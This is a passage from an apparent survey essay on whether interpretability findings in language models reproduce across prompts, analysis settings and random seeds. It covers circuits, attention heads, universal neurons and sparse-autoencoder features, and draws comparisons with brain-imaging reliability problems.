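Even the words that fill a template can affect a model's accuracy. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts and counted an answer as correct only if the model's next word was the right name. The model got 79.7% right overall, but this average combines two very different results. It failed on 93.3% of the prompts in which someone gave "the keys", and on only 7.5% of those with other objects.

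### How far the parallel with brain maps goes

A mixed circuit resembles the false overlap in the one-dimensional cortex, where the group-average map had a band that seemed to respond to two tasks although nobody had such tissue. In both cases, researchers average before applying a threshold, so the result can combine features that never occur together in any one person or prompt. The threshold can also remove a feature that only a minority of people have at a given location, or that appears in only a minority of prompts.

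The errors have different causes, however. False overlap arises because brain regions sit in different positions in different people, whereas all the prompts run through the same network. Researchers can separate a mixture of prompts by sorting them correctly, but sorting people into groups still leaves differences in position within each group.

A mixed circuit is also closer to the truth than a false overlap. Every edge in the toy circuit exists in the model and contributes to the output on some prompts. Removing all twenty would disrupt the model's behaviour throughout the dataset, as one would expect from the circuit. The mistake is to think that all twenty work together on each prompt. Some edges may also serve both mechanisms, as the 28% that appear in both the addition and entity-binding circuits probably do, whereas no tissue in the one-dimensional cortex responds to both tasks.

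Averaging over a language model's inputs is more like averaging over one person's trials than averaging over people. In *Brain signatures indexing variation in internal processing during perceptual decision-making*, people judged whether moving dots were drifting left or right while researchers recorded the electrical activity of their brains. Clustering the individual trials revealed two subtypes with different patterns of activity, although the task was the same throughout. An average over all the trials would blend the two patterns. Brain researchers still have to average many trials because single-trial recordings are so noisy. Researchers studying a language model could instead map each prompt separately and average only the maps that agree.

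## When two circuits for one task disagree

Suppose two laboratories look for the circuit behind the same task in the same model, and their circuits share only half of their edges. There are three possible explanations:

- Unstable estimates. The scores are noisy, so edges near the cut-off drop in or out of the circuit by chance.
- Different mechanisms. The laboratories used different prompts, such as different templates, and the model handles them in different ways.
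- Degeneracy. Several subgraphs can carry the same computation, and each laboratory found a different one.

Researchers can repeat the search on new prompts of the same kind to measure how much circuits differ when the mechanism has not changed. If the differences come from noisy estimates, they should shrink as researchers add prompts. To distinguish different mechanisms from degeneracy, researchers can run each circuit on the other's prompts. The circuits should still work if they carry out the same computation and fail if they implement different mechanisms.

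### Resampling and rewording the prompts

Méloux and colleagues found that edge scores vary widely between prompts, but a circuit can still be stable because an average over many prompts varies much less than a single score. Suppose edges A and B have true average scores of 1.00 and 0.95, and each has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. In a random sample of 1,000 prompts, B will rank above A about 13% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, this happens only about once in 5,000 samples. A circuit is unstable when many edges have scores this close to the cut-off.

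Méloux and colleagues measured the instability with the bootstrap. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all, and found a circuit using each dataset. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

| Task | Model | Resampled prompts | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
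|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
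| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Average | | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Paraphrasing the prompts had the smallest effect on average. In the five cases where Méloux and colleagues tried both paraphrasing and resampling, the average overlap was 0.80 with paraphrasing and 0.43 with resampling. A reader might therefore overestimate the effect of rewording from the abstract's statement that small changes to the input data "yield vastly different circuits".

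Resampling old prompts changed the circuits more than generating new prompts did, which is odd because the bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing a new sample. The circuits also differed in quality. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, circuits from resampled prompts gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 16% for circuits from paraphrased prompts. The experiments therefore probably differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts, and well-made circuits may be more stable than the average of 0.56 suggests.

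Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. In their results, only the GPT-2 small circuit for subject-verb agreement meets this threshold, and that circuit had just one edge under nearly all the settings they tried. The threshold is also hard for small circuits to meet, because two circuits of seven edges that differ in a single edge have a Jaccard index of only 0.75. They call the threshold tentative and want the field to discuss it. For now, reporting the overlap seems more useful than enforcing a threshold.

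### Changing the analysis settings

Analysis settings can affect which circuit is found more than the prompts do. Méloux and colleagues found circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct using seven combinations of scoring method, averaging method and type of corruption, then compared each with the median circuit of the seven. On the greater-than task, the median circuit had 28 edges and the circuit least similar to it had 10. They shared only 3 edges, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086, but matched the full model about equally well, disagreeing with it on 19% and 20% of prompts. This suggests that quite different sets of edges can do the task.

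On IOI, the two circuits with the lowest overlap (0.071) had 6 and 9 edges and shared one. But all seven IOI circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so the differences between them are poor evidence that the model's behaviour has several valid explanations.

The choice of edges is far from random, even when the settings vary a lot. Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small by changing several settings at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. About half of those 464 were in at least 10% of the circuits, and a few were in more than 80%. The Jaccard index weights every edge equally, so it can be low even when the most important edges are always present. As with the 70 teams that analysed one fMRI dataset, some of the disagreement may come from applying a hard threshold to similar scores.

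### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. In their task, a prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model has to continue with the target. For the corrupted prompt, they replaced the repeated words with other random ones, so the model had nothing to copy.

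The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often each appears in the models' training text, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition mixed words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. Copying follows the same rule in every condition. They ran ACDC, the edge-removal algorithm, three times per condition on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using new prompts each time, and obtained 75 circuits.

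The circuits looked specialised when compared by their edges. The share of edges that appeared in all five conditions fell from 74% in the smallest model to 27% in the largest. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the circuits worked almost as well on other bands as on their own.

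| Parameters | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 160 million | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 410 million | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1 billion | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Much of the difference between circuits came from the search. In the largest model, only 21–27% of a band's edges appeared in all three searches, but circuits from one search worked about as well on the test prompts from another. Only 1–2% of the edges found in a single condition appeared in all three searches, compared with 57–82% of the edges found in every condition.

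One sizeable difference does not show in the averages. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92% of the prompts with common words right, but circuits from the two more common bands got only 72% of the prompts with rarer words right. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the common-word circuits' edges. Rarer words therefore seem to need more of the same mechanism, much as IOI prompts with three names did in Rai and colleagues' work.

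Makou and colleagues also looked for a shared core. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. A stricter core of edges common to all five conditions recovered 14% to 71%, and did worst in the largest model. The larger core can include edges that are missing from one or two conditions, as one would expect if some edges can substitute for others.

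A further test added edges specific to one band to the strict core and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the other bands, so 97% of the gain transferred. In the smallest model, 81% of the gain transferred.

These percentages are less surprising than they look. Makou and colleagues report that band-specific edges, which they define as those that appear in only one condition, contribute very little. But the gains in this test equal the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit, so the added edges seem to include everything outside the strict core, including many edges that other bands share.

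The researchers also took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt and inserted it into a run on another. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. However, this worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer. The result shows that the models store the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but not that they compute it in the same way. The models settled on an answer later for rare words (78–90% of the way through their layers) than for common ones (61–72%).

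How strictly researchers test a circuit affects whether they can see such differences. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, instead of only the edges the search selected. When Makou and colleagues did this with the strict core, its accuracy in the largest model rose by 0.85. This lenient test can make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect, and circuits will appear to transfer even when their own edges are not sufficient.

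They repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, using another 75 circuits. On the three bands with matched word lengths, circuits were at most 2 percentage points better on their own band than on the others, and this advantage was statistically significant in only one model. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger this time, and in four of the five models, circuits transferred better from common words to rare ones than the reverse. This supports the idea that circuit size caused the one-way transfer in copying.

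### Could the tests have found a real difference?

Makou and colleagues' method would have given the same result if it always found similar circuits, so they tested it on a task with two known mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. Depending on the cue, the model had to either copy a token from the prompt or use only the final token, looking up its answer in a table memorised during training.

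Seven of the ten models learned both rules. The researchers then checked whether the rules used different parts of the model. In six models, switching off the attention heads in the last three layers impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and switching off the MLP layers there did the reverse.

In those six models, the tests detected the difference. The average Jaccard index was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. When the choice was between the two rules' answers, a circuit for one rule got only 58% right on the other, little better than guessing. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

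This is good evidence that the method can detect two largely separate mechanisms. Detecting a small difference inside a large model is harder. Makou and colleagues estimate that their copying test had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They found a significant advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models.

They attribute this advantage to the corrupted values they fed through the excluded edges, because it disappeared when they used zeros instead. But in the three largest models, using zeros removed almost all copying ability, which left little to compare. When the researchers used average activations in those models, the advantage was about 5 to 7 points. This was larger than with corrupted values but not statistically significant, so a little real specialisation remains possible.

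Differences could also exist at levels the study did not examine. ACDC kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions and still appear to share a circuit. The researchers also did not look at features inside components. A head can carry different signals on different prompts, as Franco and colleagues found for one name mover in GPT-2 small. The evidence comes from two simple tasks in one model family, so it does not show that differences between circuits are usually superficial.

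### Several routes to the same result

The term degeneracy comes from biology. In 2004, the neuroscientists Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a small neural circuit that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. They varied the properties of the neurons and the strengths of the connections between them. Hundreds of thousands of versions produced a realistic rhythm, and some with nearly identical rhythms had very different connection strengths. Two animals could therefore behave alike with very different circuit settings.

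Prinz and colleagues compared separate circuits, each with its own settings, whereas the 15 copying circuits from one Pythia model are all subgraphs of a single network with fixed weights. Degeneracy within one network raises a different problem, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates with a tiny example.

Suppose a model's input X is either 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. If a researcher fixes B at 0, A alone still gives the right output, and B alone does if A is fixed at 0. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are therefore all perfectly faithful. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between {A} and {B}, and running the model on more inputs never will. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that several explanations fit the evidence equally well, no matter how much evidence there is.

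The researcher can settle the matter with a different experiment, setting A to 1 while the input is 0. The full model then outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B predicts 0, so that circuit is wrong. Setting B to 1 instead rules out {A} in the same way. Only {A, B} matches the model in every case. In a large model, it is hard to know which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits, since a backup route may become active only on certain prompts.

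Makou and colleagues' results suggest that copying in Pythia does not work quite like this example. When they removed a circuit and left the rest of the model running, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than half a percent for the other six. A complete second route outside the circuit should have kept working, unless the corrupted values in the removed edges interfered with it. The alternative circuits therefore probably share some essential edges and differ in replaceable ones. Makou and colleagues say that showing that independent routes exist would require removing several circuits in a targeted way.

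### The dead salmon

Two circuits may also disagree because neither reflects anything the model learned. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known warning about such findings in brain imaging. It reports a scan of a dead salmon, comparing the signal while the fish was shown photographs of people with the signal during rest. The difference passed a threshold of p < 0.001 in 16 of 8,064 voxels.

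At that threshold, chance alone should produce about 8 false positives in 8,064 tests. Smoothing also makes neighbouring voxels more alike, so false positives tend to form clusters that look like active regions. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at much looser thresholds.

Their message was that researchers should correct for multiple comparisons, as most already did. When Bennett, Baird and colleagues published the study as an article under the same title, they counted 260 relevant fMRI papers from 2008 in the journal *NeuroImage*, of which 74% had made the correction. Craig Bennett told Live Science, in *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, that the aim was to persuade the minority who had not. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites an earlier review of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012, in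 which a substantial minority, 41%, reported no formal correction.

People often cite the dead salmon study as proof that fMRI itself is unreliable. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) blame the study's only picture of brain activity, which shows the active voxels before correction, while the corrected result appears only in the text. Taylor and colleagues scanned another dead fish, got the same result, and published images from before and after correction.

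*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats part of the misreading. It attributes the salmon result to "standard analyses of the time", but most published studies in the journals Bennett and colleagues checked did correct for multiple comparisons. It also describes the voxels as predictive of social emotions, but the salmon study compared photographs with rest, not one emotion with another.

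The paper also makes an argument about language models that is independent of this history, using networks with random weights as the control. Correcting for multiple comparisons is often not enough, because a random network still passes on information about its input, so a method can do far better than chance on an untrained network.

The remedy is to compare the trained network with many random ones. If B random networks have the same design, and b of them score at least as well as the trained one, then

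p = (1 + b) ÷ (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. This test can show that a circuit depends on what the model learned, but it gives no basis for choosing between two circuits that both pass.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the input from a model's activations. The researchers trained probes on each layer of BERT, an older language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 random versions of the model. When the task was to predict parts of speech, only the probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions.

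The third experiment used Pythia-160M and place names. Probes on the model's initial codes for the tokens, before any layer had processed them, explained about 45% of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude. When the researchers kept those codes but randomised the layers, probes on the last layer still explained about 38%. Probes did significantly better on the trained model's final layers than on the random ones, so training the layers had added some geographical information, but much of what the probes found was already in the initial codes.

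## What stays the same when only the random seed changes

Researchers can compare a trained network with random ones or with trained networks that differ only in their seed. A language model study can involve two seeds. Changing the language model's seed is like scanning a second person. The other seed belongs to the tool that researchers use to read the model, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is itself a small network with random starting weights. Changing the tool's seed leaves the language model as it was, so it is more like analysing the same scan twice.

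Differences between models are easy to confuse with differences between SAE training runs. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on each of two models and finds that 30% of the features match. If two SAEs trained on the same model also share only 30% of their features, the result is no evidence that the models differ. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve physics equations, varied both the network seed and the SAE seed. The features changed a lot across SAE seeds, but its measure of where causal effects are located was stable across network seeds.

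### Heads that appear on schedule

Trott studied the model's seed, using the nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The experiment looked for heads that attend to the previous token, which induction heads depend on. If A(i, j) is the share of its attention that a head at token i gives to token j, the head's score on a sentence of n tokens is

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] ÷ (n − 1)

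Trott calculated this score on sentences from ten English stories, at 16 points in training, and took the highest-scoring head in each model. A strong previous-token head emerged around step 1,000 at all four model sizes. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation and put the start between steps 512 and 2,000, within the first 1.5% of the 143,000 training steps. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more steeply, and their best heads had higher final scores.

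The heads' position was less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and the layer varied even more between models of different sizes.

The growth curves of two models of the same size trained from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, and those of models of different sizes 0.95. These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because any two curves that start flat, rise at about the same time and then level off will correlate strongly. The runs also share a training schedule in which the learning rate starts low and increases, which could account for some of the shared timing. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what the model does with the information.

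*Start Making Sense(s)* found the same pattern in heads that attend from an ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning, as in "marinated lamb". In nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model, attention to that word changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to it was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

This is not entirely separate evidence, because "marinated" is also the token just before "lamb". In the main release of the model, the researchers changed the phrase to one like "friendly sort of lamb". One of the two main heads then attended mostly to "of", as a previous-token head would, while the other still attended to "friendly".

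### Matching every head

Previous-token heads are simple and useful, so they are more likely than most heads to recur across seeds. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied every head in 26 designs of small GPT-like models. They trained each design with 50 seeds, or 5 for the largest. For each head in one run, they searched the same layer of each other run for the head with the most similar attention pattern on 100 prompts, then averaged these highest similarities across the other runs.

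In one eight-layer model, the average stability of heads across seeds was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and the drop was larger in deeper models. This is a problem for circuit research if the most interesting heads are in the middle layers.

Part of the dip in the middle layers may come from the way heads are matched. Bali and colleagues also found that heads within an early or late layer resemble each other, while those within a middle layer are more distinct. If all the heads in a layer are nearly the same, any one will match any other well, so a score of 1.0 does not show that each head has its own counterpart.

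The scores also fell as prompts got longer, which may be partly arithmetic. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head behaves identically there. If one head always attends to the first token and another always attends to the current token, they match only at the first position. Their similarity on a prompt of n tokens is therefore 1/n, which is 0.2 for 5 tokens and 0.02 for 50.

How much heads vary between seeds also depends on how the models are trained, so there is probably no single answer even for one architecture. Adding weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, made heads in the deeper models considerably more stable and left performance nearly unchanged.

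Bali and colleagues found the residual stream more stable than the heads that feed into it. But they measured the stream with a different score, one that ignores rotations of the activations, so two runs could get a perfect score even if no single dimension of one stream corresponded to a single dimension of the other.

### Universal neurons

In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that recur in GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. They called them universal neurons. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the same method in five copies of GPT-2 small. For each neuron, they calculated

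excess correlation = (best correlation with a neuron in the other model) − (best correlation after randomly mixing the other model's neurons)

The correlations were measured over 5 million tokens of text. Mixing a layer's neurons together preserves the layer's information but not the individual neurons, so the excess correlation is high only if a particular neuron has a counterpart. A neuron counted as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

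By this standard, 4.7% of neurons were universal a quarter of the way through training and 5.7% three-quarters of the way through. With a cut-off of 0.4, the final figure was 11.3%, and with 0.6 it was 2.4%. More than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. "Universal" is too strong a word, since the researchers compared models in pairs and a neuron needed a match in only one other model. The share with a match in all five can't be higher than the pairwise figure and is probably lower.

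Nandan and colleagues also removed neurons by setting their outputs to zero, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, particularly when the neurons were in the first layer. Removing all the others reportedly made little difference. Taken literally, this means that GPT-2 small can lose about 35,000 of its 37,000 neurons and work almost normally, which is hard to believe. The method description mentions "control" neurons, so the researchers may have removed a smaller set. The result suggests that universal neurons are unusually important, but it doesn't suggest that the model can do without the rest.

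### Similar parts, different predictions

Two models can also be compared by their outputs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five seeds at each of five Pythia sizes. At 4,662 places in a set of texts, they measured how far apart two runs' predictions for the next token were, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

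KL(p, q) = sum over all tokens s of p(s) × log[p(s) ÷ q(s)]

Here p and q are the probabilities that the two runs give each token. The divergence is zero if the runs agree completely. During training, the divergence went through four phases.

| Training steps | What the models are doing | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Giving all tokens about the same probability | Hardly changes |
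| 16–256 | Learning how common each token is | Rises sharply |
| 256–2,000 | Starting to use context | Falls sharply |
| After 2,000 | Using context better | Rises slowly in larger models, hardly at all in the smallest |

The models' accuracy improved throughout, even while their predictions were becoming less similar. To see how this can happen, suppose the right probability for a word is 0.9 and two runs both start at 0.1. If one moves to 0.8 and the other to 0.4, both have improved, but they now disagree.

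By the end of training, the runs agreed closely on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they agreed less after training than before it, when they agreed only because none of them had learned anything yet.

In Trott's study, previous-token heads emerged between training steps 512 and 2,000, while Fehlauer and colleagues found predictions diverging between runs in the same family of models. So a mechanism can appear in every run while the runs' predictions become less alike. Two models can share one part without being similar overall, and a list of shared heads would be a poor guide to which predictions will differ.

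### How an SAE works

The tool's seed raises a different question, because all the SAEs in a comparison read the same model. An SAE takes one activation at a time, such as the residual stream at one token, which in GPT-2 small is a list h of 768 numbers. An encoder turns h into a much longer list z, with one number for each feature, and a decoder uses z to rebuild the original:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

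ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most features to zero. In a TopK SAE, for example, it keeps only the k largest. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to minimize the squared difference between h and ĥ. Some versions use a penalty to limit how many features are active. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, which the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

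The order of the features is arbitrary, so comparing two SAEs requires matching them first:

1. Calculate the cosine similarity between every direction in one SAE and every direction in the other.

2. Pair the features one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm does this efficiently.

3. Count a pair as the same feature if its similarity is at least 0.7.

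A similarity of 0.7 means that the directions are about 45 degrees apart, which is a fairly lenient standard but still far above chance. With 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 30,000 other random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.15.

### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched features across seeds twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared in an SAE with 131,000 features trained on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% were shared in one with about 33,000 features trained on Pythia-160M.

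Some features without a counterpart were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well in an automated test. A single SAE can therefore miss many interpretable features.

The researchers trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each other SAE, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Features must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear.

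The overlap also depends on the settings. It fell as Paulo and Belrose added features or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma-2-2B SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well, but only 2% of its features closely matched those of the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

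Similarly, Gordon and colleagues found that short brain scans estimated some measures well and others poorly. Someone who judged an SAE only by its reconstruction would stop collecting data long before the features stabilized. According to a proof by Ghosh and colleagues, more data makes the features agree if, among other conditions, there is only one best set of features.

### Stable features and a shared subspace

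Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and calculated how often each feature reappeared in the other 95. They called a feature stable if it reappeared at least 95% of the time and unstable if it reappeared at most 5% of the time. With their main settings, 52% of features were stable, 10% were unstable, and the other 38% were in between.

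These figures are better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder's directions. The type of SAE also matters, and the table compares four types with similar numbers of active features. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| Type of SAE | Active features | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
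|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trained for several values of k at once) | 64 | 0.88 | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each feature) | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |

The most stable type of SAE gave the worst reconstruction. Stability is useful, but it does not show that the features are correct, since an SAE that always started from the same weights would be perfectly stable. Paulo and Belrose mention that a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 used the same seed for every SAE, which probably inflated the matches another study found between the model's layers.

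Stable features carried most of the useful signal. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing stable features did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to make up for their lower activity. Automated descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, and phrases for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones.

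Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of the unstable features are concentrated in part of the activation space, and that roughly the same part recurs with every seed, so these features are not simply noise. This can happen, for example, if activations vary within a plane and nothing favours one pair of axes. Different SAEs may then learn different axes for the same plane, just as a surveyor could locate points on a flat map using northeast and northwest axes instead of north–south and east–west ones.

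The researchers tested this idea on artificial data made from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space. Twenty of those directions lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. They also found the plane, but their features for the 20 directions in it reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the shared region is much larger than a plane. By the researchers' measure, the unstable features spanned the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. Two regions that each fill more than half the space will overlap a good deal anyway. Better evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one SAE, which did almost as well on another. The account probably explains some of the instability, and Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim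 it explains all of it.

Extra training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. This is what we would expect if some features have no unique solution.

The researchers also ran a version of the dead salmon test by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of similarity cut-offs, hardly any features were stable, but automated descriptions of the features could still score highly. Retraining an SAE with a new seed can therefore reveal a problem that plausible descriptions hide.

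### Predicting stability from a single run

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to use six simple statistics from a single run to predict which features are stable. They trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs.

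Their classifier ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% when it used only how often each feature was active. The task was easier than predicting stability for every feature, because the researchers left out features with a match in only one of the two other runs. The classifier worked nearly as well on larger Pythia models. It also worked fairly well on GPT-2 small (77%), but only after the researchers rescaled the statistics to suit that model.

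The best single predictor of a feature's stability was crowding, its average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. More crowded features were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the reverse, since an SAE could learn any of several similar directions.

The matches for crowded features were real, and didn't arise just because another SAE is bound to have some direction nearby. The researchers checked this by comparing when the features were active. A stable feature and its match in another SAE had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, while the median for the next-best match was at most 0.03.

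This does not fit well with the artificial data, in which the 20 directions crowded into a plane were the unstable ones. But Lim and colleagues checked the activity of stable features only, so the unstable ones could still come from a shared subspace. Their result does suggest that crowding alone does not make a feature arbitrary.

### How far the comparison with brains goes

The unstable features resemble the conserved motifs of the prefrontal cortex in that a larger pattern recurs although the exact units do not. But a motif's position is a fact about a person. Ladwig and colleagues could map someone's language patch and then confirm its location with a language task. The 96 SAEs were all trained on the same layer of the same model, so the differences between their features cannot be differences between individuals. If the surveyor's account is right, there may be no correct set of axes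 to find, even with more data.

A subspace also lacks the layout of a motif, in which one patch lies next to another. It has only a range of directions that features can combine. In this respect it is more like the shared space in hyperalignment, where patterns match but individual voxels need not.

Trott's previous-token heads are a closer counterpart to a motif. Each model has its own, researchers can find them by where they attend, and their locations differ slightly between models trained from different seeds. These experiments have not shown that a whole circuit recurs in the same way, with the same kinds of heads connected in the same order.

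For SAEs, the practical lesson is closer to the one from reliability studies. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers report how stable their features are across seeds and treat an SAE as one valid approximation among several. To support a claim about a single feature, researchers need to check for it in at least one other SAE trained on the same model. If the feature is missing there but the subspace remains, they can still test what the subspace does, for example by removing all of it at once instead of one direction at a time.

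## Comparing model families by function

Models from different families have different numbers of layers and units. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers with 1,280 units each in its residual stream, while Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 each, and the two were trained on different text. Unit 1,000 in the 35th layer of GPT-2 Large therefore has no counterpart at the same position in Llama.

The functional localizer avoids this problem in models as it does in brains. In each model, researchers find the units that respond to a contrast, then compare how those units behave across models. They can also remove the units and see what the model can no longer do.

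### A language localizer for models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed the stimuli that neuroscientists use to find language regions, 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonwords, each 12 items long. They recorded every unit's activation at the output of every layer, and calculated for each unit

t = (mean on sentences − mean on nonwords) ÷ √(variance on sentences/240 + variance on nonwords/240)

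The researchers took the units with the highest t values, usually the top 1%, as each model's language units. In Llama-3.1-8B, that is 1,310 of 131,072 units. They studied 18 models, ten of them in the language experiments. On new material, the chosen units again responded more to sentences than to nonwords, and they were less active for equations and computer code.

Removing the language units lowered the average score on three language benchmarks from 73 to 45, while removing the same number of random units lowered it only to 71. The language units mattered more than the random ones in all ten models, which come from six families.

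The size of the effect varied a lot between models. Removing 0.125% of units lowered scores by 12 points on average, but Gemma-2B lost 24 points and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost less than 2.

It is less clear that these units are specific to language. Several models produced gibberish after losing them; Mistral-7B, for example, continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool". People with damage to their language regions can often still do arithmetic, but AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model in this state cannot do any task presented in words. Removing random units controls for the number of units lost, but does not rule out that every task depends on the language units.

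### Mixed results for reasoning

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried two localizers for other abilities. The first contrasted 100 hard arithmetic problems with 100 easy ones, to find a counterpart of the brain's multiple-demand network. The second, for theory of mind (the ability to reason about what other people believe), contrasted 10 stories in which someone holds a false belief with 10 in which a photograph, map or other record is outdated.

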